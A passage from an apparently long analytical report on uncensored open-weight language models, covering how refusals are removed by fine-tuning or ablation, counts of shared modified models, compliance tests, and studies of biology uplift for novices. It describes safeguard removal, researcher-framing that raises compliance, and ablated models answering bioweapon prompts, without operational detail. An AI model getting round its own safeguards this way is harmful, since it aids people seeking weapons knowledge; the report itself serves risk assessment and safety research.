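In most of the experiments above, researchers removed the refusals themselves and kept the original model for comparison. Someone who wants an uncensored model doesn't need to do this, because other people have already modified and shared thousands of open-weight models. Whoever shared a model may also have compressed it, trained it further or combined it with another one, so its behaviour can differ from the original's for reasons other than the loss of its refusals.

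### From fine-tunes to ablation

Most of the uncensored models people shared in 2023 were fine-tunes. Making one took example conversations and computing power, though sometimes little of it. According to *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a study of modified models shared online, one team removed most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200.

Ablation spread after Arditi and colleagues described the refusal direction in June 2024. It needs no examples of compliance and no further training, and automated tools have since made it much easier. One tool can remove a model's refusals in a few minutes, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 NPR report published by WXXI News. Noam Schwartz, whose company Alice tests AI models for safety, says in the report that the job used to take a senior data scientist but anyone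 with a $400 laptop can now do it.

Unlike fine-tuning, ablation does not train a model on new text. As ablation spreads, the typical uncensored model therefore becomes less likely to contain biological knowledge that the original model lacked.

A model labelled "uncensored" may also have been changed in other ways. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* notes that people merge models that have lost their safety training with other models to make more powerful ones. A merged model could contain facts that only one of its parent models had learned. A researcher would have to test it against both parents to find out whether it had any new knowledge.

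### What the counts include

WXXI News reports that one model-sharing site lists more than 6,000 ablated models, up from about 600 in 2024, but doesn't explain how it counted them. It also cites a finding by NCITE, a US counterterrorism research consortium, that ablated models on the site outnumber those whose makers removed refusals in other ways.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* searched names, tags and descriptions for words that often mark a model without safeguards, and found 8,608 repositories, most of which hold one model. One of the words was "roleplay", so the count may include storytelling models that still have their refusals. The maker of one automated tool gave a narrower count in a Financial Times interview, published in The Irish Times in May 2026 as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. He said that people had made more than 3,500 models with his tool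 and that others had downloaded them 13 million times.

| Source | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| WXXI News | More than 6,000 | Ablated models on one site in 2026, with no counting rule given |
| CBS News | More than 8,000 | Search results for "abliterated" on one site in 2026 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | 8,608 | Repositories that matched any of a list of words, October 2025 |
| The Irish Times | More than 3,500 | Models made with one tool, by its maker's own count |

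These counts can't simply be added together, because the same model may appear in several of them. None of them gives the number of distinct models. More than half of the models in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* are in a format designed for ordinary computers, and many entries may be repackaged copies of the same modified model. Such duplication can't easily explain the tenfold rise since 2024, provided the two figures follow the same counting rule.

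Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users. Someone who runs a model on a new machine may have to download it again, so thirteen million downloads could come from far fewer people. The main sharing site doesn't publish figures for individual people.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports that the top 5% of publishers account for more than 60% of downloads, so the quality of a few publishers' work affects many users. Popularity doesn't guarantee quality. In the online post *I bet abliteration's cost was sloppy implementation*, a hobbyist describes one ablated Qwen model with more than 200,000 downloads as crudely made.

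Some people can now use uncensored models online without downloading them. In October 2025, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one uncensored model among 529 on a large service that gives customers access to models over the internet. At least one company now specialises in selling access to uncensored models. Its co-founder says that the service helps security teams reproduce attackers' behaviour, but the company has not yet introduced robust identity checks, according to SC Media. Wright (2026) reported the launch of a cheaper version on 23 October 2026. Users of a hosted service do not need suitable hardware of their own. Unlike a model on a private computer, a hosted service also has an operator who could monitor requests and block some.

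Little is known about what people do with these models. WXXI News mentions users who said they had generated pornography, someone on a cybercrime forum who recommended refusal removal to a would-be phone scammer, and a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives. It also describes legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and simulating attacks for law enforcement. None of its examples of actual use concerns biology.

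### How willing the models are

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* also tested 20 modified models on unsafe requests, which covered subjects such as election disinformation, crime and evading regulation. The modified models complied with 80.0% of requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied at least as often as versions with 70 billion. The modified models still failed to comply with a fifth of the requests on average, so an "uncensored" label doesn't guarantee that a model will answer everything.

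The Financial Times reports in The Irish Times that modified models it tested with Alice answered prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. Its journalists also removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, and the modified model then responded on topics the original had refused to discuss.

The newspaper does not report an accuracy score for these answers. If its version of Llama behaved like the ablated Llama-3.3 70B in the FAR.AI study, whose WMDP-Bio accuracy did not change, the new answers drew on knowledge already in the released Llama.

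### The Tech Against Terrorism pilot

Fewer tests include both community models and models that still refuse. One is *AI Terrorism Blind Spot*, published on 1 July 2026 by Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. Two of the open-weight models were community versions without refusals, which third parties had made and published on ordinary model-sharing sites.

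Every request was a single question in English, with no follow-up and no retry after a refusal. The organisation presented each request in three versions. One stated a harmful purpose, one gave no harmful purpose and one claimed to come from a researcher.

Overall, 57% of the responses were full refusals. Another 15% began with a refusal but then supplied the content, and a count based only on refusal phrases could easily have recorded these as safe. The two community versions complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

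Compliance rose from 17% when a request included a stated harmful purpose to 42% when the same request was presented as research. The technical content and the models' weights were the same in both cases, so the research claim made the models more willing to comply without giving them new knowledge.

These figures also limit how much refusal removal can increase compliance. If a model complies with 17% of openly harmful requests, its compliance can rise by at most 83 percentage points, but by only 58 if it already complies with 42% of the same requests when the user claims to be a researcher. Someone willing to lie about their purpose therefore gains less from an uncensored model than someone who openly states a harmful one.

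The pilot included requests about biological weapons, according to LBC's *AI chatbots pose 'national security threat', warns expert*, but the published results don't give a separate compliance rate for them. The overall figures can't replace that rate because refusals varied too much between subjects. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons.

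The sample is also small for judging one model on one kind of misuse. If the responses were divided evenly, each model would have about 90, or three or four for each of the 26 kinds of misuse. One model's compliance rate on biological weapons alone might therefore depend on a handful of answers.

LBC reports another weakness, which affects the ranking of the closed chatbots but not the results for the community versions. The organisation tested Anthropic's Claude in a more advanced paid version and the others in their lightest consumer setting, so Claude's first place among them did not come from a like-for-like comparison.

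Tech Against Terrorism warns against treating a refusal rate as a safety rating, because the severity of the help a model gives matters more than how often it declines. For the two community versions, it published compliance rates but no accuracy scores to compare with those of the original models. The pilot therefore shows that both models were willing to help, but not whether removing refusals changed their knowledge.

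### The comparison with a search engine

A compliant answer may contain nothing that a web search wouldn't have found. To measure what the model added, the organisation had an automated agent run web searches for each request. It then compiled what a competent person could have found in a comparable time and graded how far the model's answer went beyond that.

Suppose someone asks a model how to bake sourdough bread. It gives the same ingredients, times and temperatures as the search results, plus advice on rescuing dough that hasn't risen. Only that advice counts in the model's favour, but a grader who doesn't know about baking will credit it even if it's wrong.

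Around a third of all responses gave usable help beyond what is easy to find by searching. Assuming that no full refusals gave such help, this is about three-quarters of the other responses.

The organisation says that graders must also check the accuracy of answers about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. On these requests, fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public information. Nine of them gave practical and technically accurate content, but the organisation's only specific example concerns explosives.

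This test is more demanding than counting refusals, but its result depends on how good the search is. An automated agent may miss a source that a determined person would find, which would make the model look more useful than it is. The wider dispute over whether search already supplies the same information is therefore unresolved.

The comparison also can't show whether uncensoring a model added to its knowledge, because the uncensored model's answer could go well beyond the search results and still contain only facts already stored in the original model.

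### Crimson Flare's claims about biological weapons

In its 2026 report *Avoiding Total Abliteration*, the research group Crimson Flare warns that modified models could guide malicious but inexperienced people through the steps of making explosives or chemical and biological weapons, according to a1.ro's *Cum ar putea AI să ajute teroriștii*. The group found that some models gave only general or useless information, but others gave enough detail that it called their spread a serious risk to national security.

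Origo's *Baljós figyelmeztetés* (2026) reports that the group still considers the risk of a chemical or biological terrorist attack generally very low, because such weapons are technically difficult to produce. The necessary knowledge and skills mostly belong to scientists at specialist institutions, and the fear is that an uncensored model could make that knowledge available to anyone.

La Nouvelle Tribune points out that the report doesn't support the claim that an inexperienced person could make a working weapon with only an AI model's help. They would still need practical experience, equipment and specialist skills.

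The press accounts describe how detailed the models' answers were, but they mention no comparison with the original models and no score for biological accuracy. If refusal removal exposes existing knowledge, we would expect the reported mixture of useless and detailed answers, because some original models contain far more biological knowledge than others. However, the mixture could also come from differences in how well people removed the refusals.

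### What removal damages

Removing refusals can make a model worse at other things. In the FAR.AI study, fine-tuning on examples of compliance lowered the quality of several models' ordinary answers, while ablation had little effect. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) found that changes in mean capability ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 percentage points across 42 modified models.

Tests of ability can miss changes in judgement. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) looked for such changes by giving models a task they never refused. Because there were no refusals to remove, any difference between an original model and its ablated version would be a side effect.

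Fafuła asked each model to predict whether each of 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall over the following week. He used 18 weeks of data and repeated each prediction five times, for 5,400 decisions per model. Every model received the same analysts' briefs and written debate. Weekly price movements are close to random, so a consistent difference between two models would reflect their tendencies rather than skill.

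The study compared Google's Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (30 billion) with ablated versions released by a single community publisher. For each decision, the model also had to write a sentence arguing against its own choice, and Fafuła counted the words in it that expressed doubt or uncertainty.

| Effect of ablation | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions that a stock would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
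| Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words of doubt per 100 words | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |

Both ablated models were more optimistic than their originals. Each pair received the same evidence, and the gap persisted in weeks when the market fell, so the rising market can't explain it. Neither ablated model was better than its original at choosing stocks.

Fafuła argues that the models were not simply speaking more freely, since that should have raised stated confidence in both. Qwen's rose clearly, but Gemma's fell slightly. Gemma's change is tiny, so the argument depends largely on the fact that its confidence did not rise.

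Both ablated models expressed less doubt, but all four models remained highly consistent when asked for the same prediction again. The drop in cautious language therefore did not show that the ablated models had become more decisive.

These results come from a draft by one independent researcher, who used a single task in Polish and one publisher's ablated models. Only the rise in optimism confirmed a preregistered prediction. Fafuła finalized the list of doubt words after data collection began, and he treats the result based on it as exploratory. The study included no biology.

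Fafuła suggests that the optimism could be part of a broader tendency to be positive or agreeable. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, similarly says in WXXI News that some ablated models cheerfully encourage a user who wants to build a bomb. His remark is an anecdote, and if the original model refuses the request, there is no answer to compare for encouragement. Testing whether ablation itself makes a model more encouraging would require a task that both versions perform, like the stock predictions.

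Fafuła also found two problems that could mislead anyone who tests community models. The ablated Gemma came with an outdated formatting file that garbled its instructions, so he discarded the first results and reran the test with the correct file. In an earlier pilot, he had compared an original model with an ablated one, each compressed with different software. The pilot's main finding did not hold up when he used uncompressed copies.

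Many community models are compressed, which could distort the results of a biology test. If a downloaded model scored lower than its original, the cause might be the compression or a faulty file. A higher score could also be misleading if the original was faulty. A fair test would compress both models to the same level and check that they received identical instructions.

### Confident wrong answers

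A model may refuse a request because it lacks the knowledge to answer, not only because the request is harmful, as the post *I bet abliteration's cost was sloppy implementation* points out. Joad and colleagues found that refusals of harmful requests share a core component with refusals of requests that lack information or exceed the model's abilities. Deleting that component could therefore make a model less likely to decline questions it lacks the knowledge to answer.

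Suppose a model is asked 100 difficult questions about garden plants (the figures are invented). It answers 60 correctly and 10 wrongly, and says it doesn't know the other 30. After losing the ability to decline, it guesses on those 30 and gets them all wrong. Its score is still 60, but it now gives 40 wrong answers instead of 10, and the user has no easy way to tell which answers are guesses.

Less cautious wording would make such guesses harder to spot. Fafuła's study found a drop in words of doubt, which suggests that this could happen, but Gemma's stated confidence was slightly lower, so models don't all change in the same way. Arditi and colleagues found lower TruthfulQA scores after ablation, which also suggests more false answers on some general subjects. Neither study shows how often an ablated model gives a confident wrong answer about biology.

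None of the biology experiments described so far measured this either. The usual scoring of WMDP-Bio doesn't allow "I don't know" as an answer, so a shift from that answer to guessing wouldn't change the score. The compliance tests don't count errors.

Harmless questions would be enough to test whether removing refusals makes a model less reliable. Researchers could give the original and modified models the same difficult biology questions, ask for written answers and allow "I don't know" as a response. Experts would mark each answer as correct, wrong or declined and record how certain it sounded. If the modified model gave more wrong answers that sounded certain, and no more correct ones, this would show that it had become less reliable without gaining knowledge.

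Such errors would make a high compliance rate less useful. Someone without training in biology may not notice a wrong answer until an experiment fails, and may not know which step caused the failure. An expert is more likely to catch the mistake but needs the model less. Legitimate users face the same problem, since a wrong answer about a medicine, stated confidently, can harm them.

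## Tests in which people used a willing model

Compliance and accuracy scores measure a model working alone. A person using the model has to know what to ask, notice wrong answers and, in a laboratory, carry out the advice by hand. Three studies measured how much people accomplished in biology with a language model's help. Only one, from 2023, used an uncensored open-weight model.

### The Llama-2 exercise of 2023

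Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, recruited 17 people for an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The participants' knowledge of biology ranged from none to that of graduate students in synthetic biology. Each participant used two versions of Llama-2 side by side, the ordinary chat version ("Base") and an uncensored fine-tune ("Spicy"). Llama-2, with 70 billion parameters, was then the largest open-weight model.

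Participants had one to three hours to find out whether someone could obtain the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, and could also search the web. The researchers chose that virus partly because people now have enough immunity to make a new pandemic from it unlikely.

The researchers told participants to state a malicious purpose openly. They wanted to imitate a future model with reliable safeguards, and they expected even Llama-2 to refuse plainly malicious requests. Eleven of the 17 participants followed this instruction closely.

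Base almost always refused these requests, while Spicy nearly always tried to answer, though it often mentioned ethics or the law first. All but one of the participants said that Spicy was much more helpful. The researchers also compared the chat logs with a private checklist of the information someone would need. No participant obtained all of it, but one came very close, and several learned that the project would be feasible for someone with suitable laboratory skills. Spicy could supply the items that participants had missed when the researchers asked about them. But the researchers already knew what to ask and which answers to ignore, so this is better evidence of what the model can provide than of what a novice could get from it.

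Judging by the Tech Against Terrorism pilot, the difference between the two versions would be smaller for someone who lied about their purpose. Gopal and colleagues acknowledge that models of the time might give out the same kind of knowledge if the request looked harmless.

### Virology papers in the modified model

Other developers had trained Spicy to stop refusing, and Gopal and colleagues then trained it further on published virology papers. Either round of training could therefore be the reason Spicy gave a better answer than Base.

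The researchers report that the virology training did not appreciably improve the model's accuracy or capabilities. That is plausible, because the training cost only about $20, but they give no figures.

They also state that Base has the same capabilities as Spicy, and that someone who works hard enough to get around its refusals can access them. They again base this claim on their own trials of the models, without published scores. If they are right, Spicy's advantage was mostly its willingness to answer, which would agree with the later FAR.AI results for Llama-3.

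### No group with only the internet

Everyone in the exercise had a language model, so the study can't measure uplift. It had no comparison group of similar people who were given the same amount of time and a search engine instead.

In an online discussion of the paper, *Will releasing the weights of large language models grant*, one commenter guessed that people with Google would have done better than people using Llama-2, which made many errors. Another guessed the opposite, and neither had data. Another criticism was that a few hours left no time for slower alternatives, such as reading textbooks, taking a course or paying a biology student for explanations. Adding an internet-only group would have answered the main criticism but not this one.

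Gopal and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that a model makes information easier to use, because it summarises papers, suggests search terms and saves the user from visiting many websites. They add that people are more likely to attempt something that looks easy and feasible, but do not claim that Llama-2 provides information that people could not find elsewhere. The argument is reasonable, but a comparison with search could have tested whether a model is faster and easier to use. The team later accepted that the paper does not show whether open models of the time were worse than an internet search, and agreed that a control study could be useful, but maintained that future open models would be more capable.

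### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Two and a half years later, a much larger study included the missing internet-only group. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Between June and August 2025, participants worked on their own in a physical laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Half came from biological fields of study, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main methods.

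The five tasks imitated the laboratory work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used materials chosen for safety. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. They had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

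The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The table gives the results for each task. The success rates for individual tasks are calculated from the published differences and ratios, except those for growing cells.

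| Task | With language models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

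The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. Growing cells came closest to a clear benefit. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with language models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. The researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks, so a single significant result could be due to chance.

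Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimate that language models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 12 in 100 novices could complete a task with the internet alone, this estimate implies that about 17 could with a language model, though the true figure could plausibly be from 9 to 31.

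The interval is wide because few people succeeded. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group would complete the core tasks. With the success rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models had no effect, though the combined estimate makes a very large effect unlikely.

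Completion rates also leave out partial progress. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the share of people who completed the step was higher in the group with language models. Access to a model seems to have helped people get started and get further, even when they did not finish.

The trial left out much of what a real project would require. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of it, particularly the DNA assembly. They caution that their results don't show whether participants could set up a working laboratory or carry out a whole project.

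### Safety classifiers and trained refusals

Participants used closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, with the safety classifiers switched off. A safety classifier is a separate program that screens requests to a model or the model's replies. Switching it off leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model can still refuse as it was trained to. Hong and colleagues neither mention removing these trained refusals nor report how often the models refused.

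The models in the trial were therefore less restricted than the public versions, but not necessarily uncensored. Refusals probably had little effect on the results, because growing a standard line of laboratory cells is ordinary work and participants had no reason to mention a malicious purpose. The researchers also described wrong answers in the chat transcripts as a problem, but not refusals. Without a count of the remaining refusals, though, nobody can say how much they hindered participants.

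The choice of tasks creates the same difficulty. The researchers made the tasks harmless to keep the trial safe, but models rarely refuse harmless requests. Even if the trial had included a version without refusals, it would probably have found little difference.

### Novices on computer-based biology tasks

Novices gained much more in a study that tested written answers and computer code instead of laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared people with and without language models on eight sets of biology tasks relevant to misuse. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which were also used in the laboratory trial.

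Access to models raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a three-and-a-half-fold increase. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the share of right answers.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with language models, while experts scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% with the internet alone and 41.3% with models, while experts scored 31.0%. Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests for which the study had expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on these two tests, so experts might have done better with equal time.

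Ten of the study's 57 participants, from backgrounds such as English and film, did the tasks that needed no programming. They alternated between working with and without models, so each person served as their own comparison. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds, and most completed a single programming task, either with models or without them.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a test of molecular biology methods, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices using models scored 25.3%. Many participants checked the models' answers, and about half expressed doubt about which model to trust. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people sometimes trusted the models too little. A model's score alone can therefore overstate how well a novice will do when using it.

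The two 2026 studies used some of the same models, so differences in the models can't easily explain why the benefits were so different. The difference in tasks is a more likely reason. A language model can supply most of a written answer, but it can't handle cells or notice contamination that the user hasn't described or photographed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not show how its results would carry over to a laboratory.

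### How often safeguards got in the way

Zhang and colleagues did not switch off the models' safeguards for the study, and they say that 89.6% of participants with models reported little difficulty getting round them. They inferred this figure from general notes of a paragraph or more that participants wrote after each task. An automated annotator checked the notes for signs that participants had struggled with refusals or safety filters, and the 89.6% are those whose notes contained none. The suggested topics for the notes included times when a model was unhelpful or frustrating but didn't specifically mention refusals, so some people may have met refusals and not written about them.

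The coding also recorded a model's refusal at least once for 24.7% of participants with language models and for 22.1% of those without, who had no model that could refuse them, so the label must have been applied to something else in many cases. The published percentages fit a total of 77 in the group with models, but the study had only 57 people, so some were probably counted more than once.

Participants may also have been better than ordinary novices at getting past safeguards. Some had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them, and the paper describes the group as including expert red teamers, who deliberately look for ways around a model's protections.

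Results from one set of tasks, a long virology design problem, hint that refusals can matter. Participants scored 53.4% with language models and 58.2% without, so access to models did not help. When the researchers gave the same problem to four models directly, two refused most or all of the requests. Refusals may also have held participants back, but the researchers think the main reason was that they had given every participant the key scientific paper, which left less for a model to add. They had also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions. Because all three factors could have affected the result, it is weak evidence of what removing refusals would have done.

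Even taken at face value, the 89.6% figure would mean that safeguards rarely blocked these participants on these tasks, so removing refusals would have added little. The figure would not show that refusals are useless against openly malicious requests, which Base almost always refused in the Llama-2 exercise.

### Errors that a willing model still makes

Wrong answers were a problem in all three studies. In the Llama-2 exercise, the models invented citations and scientific facts, and participants wasted a lot of time on them. In the laboratory trial, models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. Participants with models requested their first materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate.

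Between the second and eighth weeks of the laboratory trial, participants with models came to rate them as less useful, while participants without models came to believe more strongly that one would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in words. Participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

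On the computer-based tasks, people who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time with models and 35% without. People using models judged their own answers better, but their confidence was still unreliable.

Refusal removal does nothing to correct these errors, and none of the three studies tested whether it makes them more common.

### What these designs can and cannot show about uncensored models

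The studies differ in who took part, which models they used and what they compared.

| | Gopal and colleagues | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 17 | 153 | 57 |
| Models | Open-weight, with and without refusals | Closed, safety classifiers off | Closed, safeguards on |
| Internet-only group | No | Yes | Yes |
| What they measured | Information in chat logs | Completed laboratory tasks | Correct answers and code |

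None of these studies isolates the effect of refusals. Gopal and colleagues come closest, because the same people used a model with and without refusals, but the virology training confounds the comparison. The other two studies have the internet-only group that the Llama-2 exercise lacked, but neither compares a model with an otherwise identical version that doesn't refuse.

Their results still give a rough guide to uncensored models of the same period. Participants in the laboratory trial could use several leading models, including o3, which SecureBio judged more reliable than even OpenAI's specially trained gpt-oss. An uncensored open-weight model of that time would probably not have helped participants more, unless refusals were holding them back. This reasoning doesn't extend to later models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. People may also have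 become better at using models since then.

An uncensored model could raise success rates without refusal removal being the cause. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 of 100 novices complete a task with the internet alone and 52 complete it with an uncensored model. If 50 would have completed it with the ordinary version, refusal removal accounts for only two of the extra 12. If the ordinary version refuses every useful question and leaves the number at 40, refusal removal accounts for all 12. A trial can distinguish these cases only if it includes an internet-only group, a group with the ordinary model and a group with the uncensored one.

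Such a trial is hard to run with dangerous biology, because researchers should not help novices get answers to the requests that ordinary models refuse. Researchers could avoid this by training a model to refuse questions about something harmless, such as beekeeping, and then removing those refusals from a copy. They would randomly assign novices to the refusing model, the copy or the internet alone, and give them the same practical beekeeping task. The difference between the two model groups would show how much refusals hinder a person who can also search the web. It would not show how a determined attacker would behave, since an attacker might spend much longer looking for another source.

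## When willingness alone matters for misuse

In the experiments described so far, ablation made models far more willing to answer dangerous questions without measurably adding to their knowledge of biology. Someone could use that result to argue that uncensored models are harmless:

1. Refusal removal adds no biological knowledge to a model.
2. Only added knowledge raises the risk of misuse.
3. Therefore uncensored models add no risk.

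The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The evidence for the first premise is fairly strong for ablation, at least for knowledge that multiple-choice tests cover. It is weaker for uncensored fine-tunes, because their extra training may include some biology. The second premise is about what people can do with a model, and comparing the model's test scores before and after removing refusals can't settle that.

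When the school in the earlier example lifts its ban on discussing batteries, the chemistry tutor learns nothing new, but a pupil who asks why a battery goes flat now gets an explanation. Misuse depends on what the pupil learns, but the second premise is only about the tutor's knowledge.

### Conditions under which willingness raises risk

Lifting the ban helps the pupil only if the tutor understands batteries, the ban was what kept the pupil from an explanation, no textbook to hand explains the subject as well, and the pupil can follow the explanation and use it. The same conditions apply to a language model:

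1. The model holds correct knowledge that is relevant to the task.
2. Its refusals were what stopped the user from getting that knowledge.
3. The user has no equally good source at hand.
4. The user can judge the answer and act on it.

If all four conditions hold, refusal removal lets someone do something harmful that they couldn't do before, even though the model has learned nothing new. In that case, the second premise is false. If any one condition fails completely, removal gives that person little extra help with that task. Usually the conditions hold to some degree, so the added risk can be anything from negligible to large.

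A weak model does not meet the first condition. The smallest code-writing model in Carleo and colleagues' study almost never refused but succeeded in at most half of its attempts. A model trained without hazardous biology can be generally capable and still have little hazardous knowledge for refusal removal to expose. The knowledge must also be relevant, since a model that explains perfectly how vaccines work may lack any knowledge of the step where a real project gets stuck.

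Refusals are often a weaker barrier than they look. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, claiming to be a researcher more than doubled compliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove a model's safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious users. Skill now matters less than incentive, because people can download a model that somebody else has modified.

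The last two conditions are hard to meet together. Experts can judge an answer and act on it but usually have other good sources, while novices lack both those sources and the skill to use what they are told. Someone with laboratory training who works outside their own speciality might meet both conditions, but the laboratory trial tested only novices.

An average over many users can therefore hide the few for whom all four conditions hold, and those few could matter a great deal if the harm is severe. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, government AI institutes and developers' reports on their models now treat a major terrorist attack that uses AI, including a biological one, as a credible concern. This is a judgement about what is possible, not an estimate of how likely such an attack is or how much refusal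 removal would contribute.

None of this shows that uncensored models are dangerous. A conclusion based on a false premise is unsupported, but it could still be true of a particular model.

### GLM-5.2, a model that refused little at release

A model that already answers most dangerous questions when it is released barely meets the second condition, because it has few refusals to remove. The Chinese company Z.ai released one such open-weight model, GLM-5.2, in June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. Overall, it was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

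CAISI put a private set of sensitive biology questions to GLM-5.2 and several other models. GLM-5.2 answered much more often and in more detail than the US models, but less often than the other Chinese models. The comparison probably exaggerates how much the models' training differs, because CAISI tested the public versions of the US models, including any separate classifiers that screen requests, while GLM-5.2 had only the refusals trained into its weights. The comparison is still fair for users, because anyone who runs GLM-5.2 at home also runs it without outside filters.

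In a second evaluation, the non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of dual-use biology tasks, which can serve either medicine or weapons, and the model refused none of them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports this result second-hand from TechCrunch. CAISI's ranking implies that GLM-5.2 declined at least some of the questions CAISI asked. The two results most likely differ because the questions did. Llama-3.3 70B's compliance also varied widely between two test sets.

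On SaferAI's tasks, refusal removal could not have increased GLM-5.2's compliance. In an invented example, a released model answers 90% of dangerous questions and is right on 80% of those it answers, so a user gets a correct answer 72% of the time. Raising its compliance to 95% would increase that to 76%. The uncensored version would add almost no risk, but that would be little reassurance, because the original release would already carry almost all of it.

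Neither evaluation shows that GLM-5.2's answers to such questions are right. CAISI states that its biology test measures compliance and detail, not accuracy. SaferAI places the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and cybersecurity tasks, which is indirect evidence of ability but doesn't show how many of the detailed answers in CAISI's test were correct.

CAISI also tried publicly known prompts for getting around refusals. These often made GLM-5.2's replies less detailed, so a user who relies on them may get a worse answer than the model could give. Removing refusals therefore still has some value for users who know such prompts, because ablation did little harm to answer quality in tests by Dombrowski and colleagues. CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with refusals removed, and it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse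 the model.

### The conditions that each case tests

Each experiment covered so far tests one or two of the four conditions. The table lists the conditions each experiment bears on most directly.

| Case | Condition tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 | Model has the knowledge; refusal is the barrier | Accuracy of 51% to 85% on mild questions; four of the 11 original models complied with under 5% of dangerous requests |
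| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Model has the knowledge; no equally good source | Relevant information on every stage tested once refusals were gone; rival open models did about as well |
| Models trained without hazardous biology | Model has the knowledge | Scores near chance on the completion test, so little to expose |
| Tech Against Terrorism pilot | Refusal is the barrier; no equally good source | Compliance of 17% with a harmful purpose and 42% with a research one; about a third of responses went beyond search |
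| GLM-5.2 | Refusal is the barrier | No refusals on one set of biology tasks, some on another |
| Llama-2 exercise | Refusal is the barrier | The ordinary version refused almost all openly malicious requests |
| Laboratory trial | No equally good source; user can act | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models, 6.6% with the internet alone |
| Computer-based biology tasks | No equally good source; user can judge | Accuracy of over 17% with models, about 5% with the internet alone |

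No case tests all four conditions on the same people, model and task. Combining the rows is risky because the model that clearly had the knowledge in one study isn't the one novices used in another.

The table also shows why people can cite sound experiments and reach opposite conclusions. The laboratory trial and the computer-based tasks required different things of users after the model had answered, so someone who relies on the trial will conclude that willingness hardly matters, while someone who relies on the tasks will conclude that it could matter a lot.

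### A worked comparison with search

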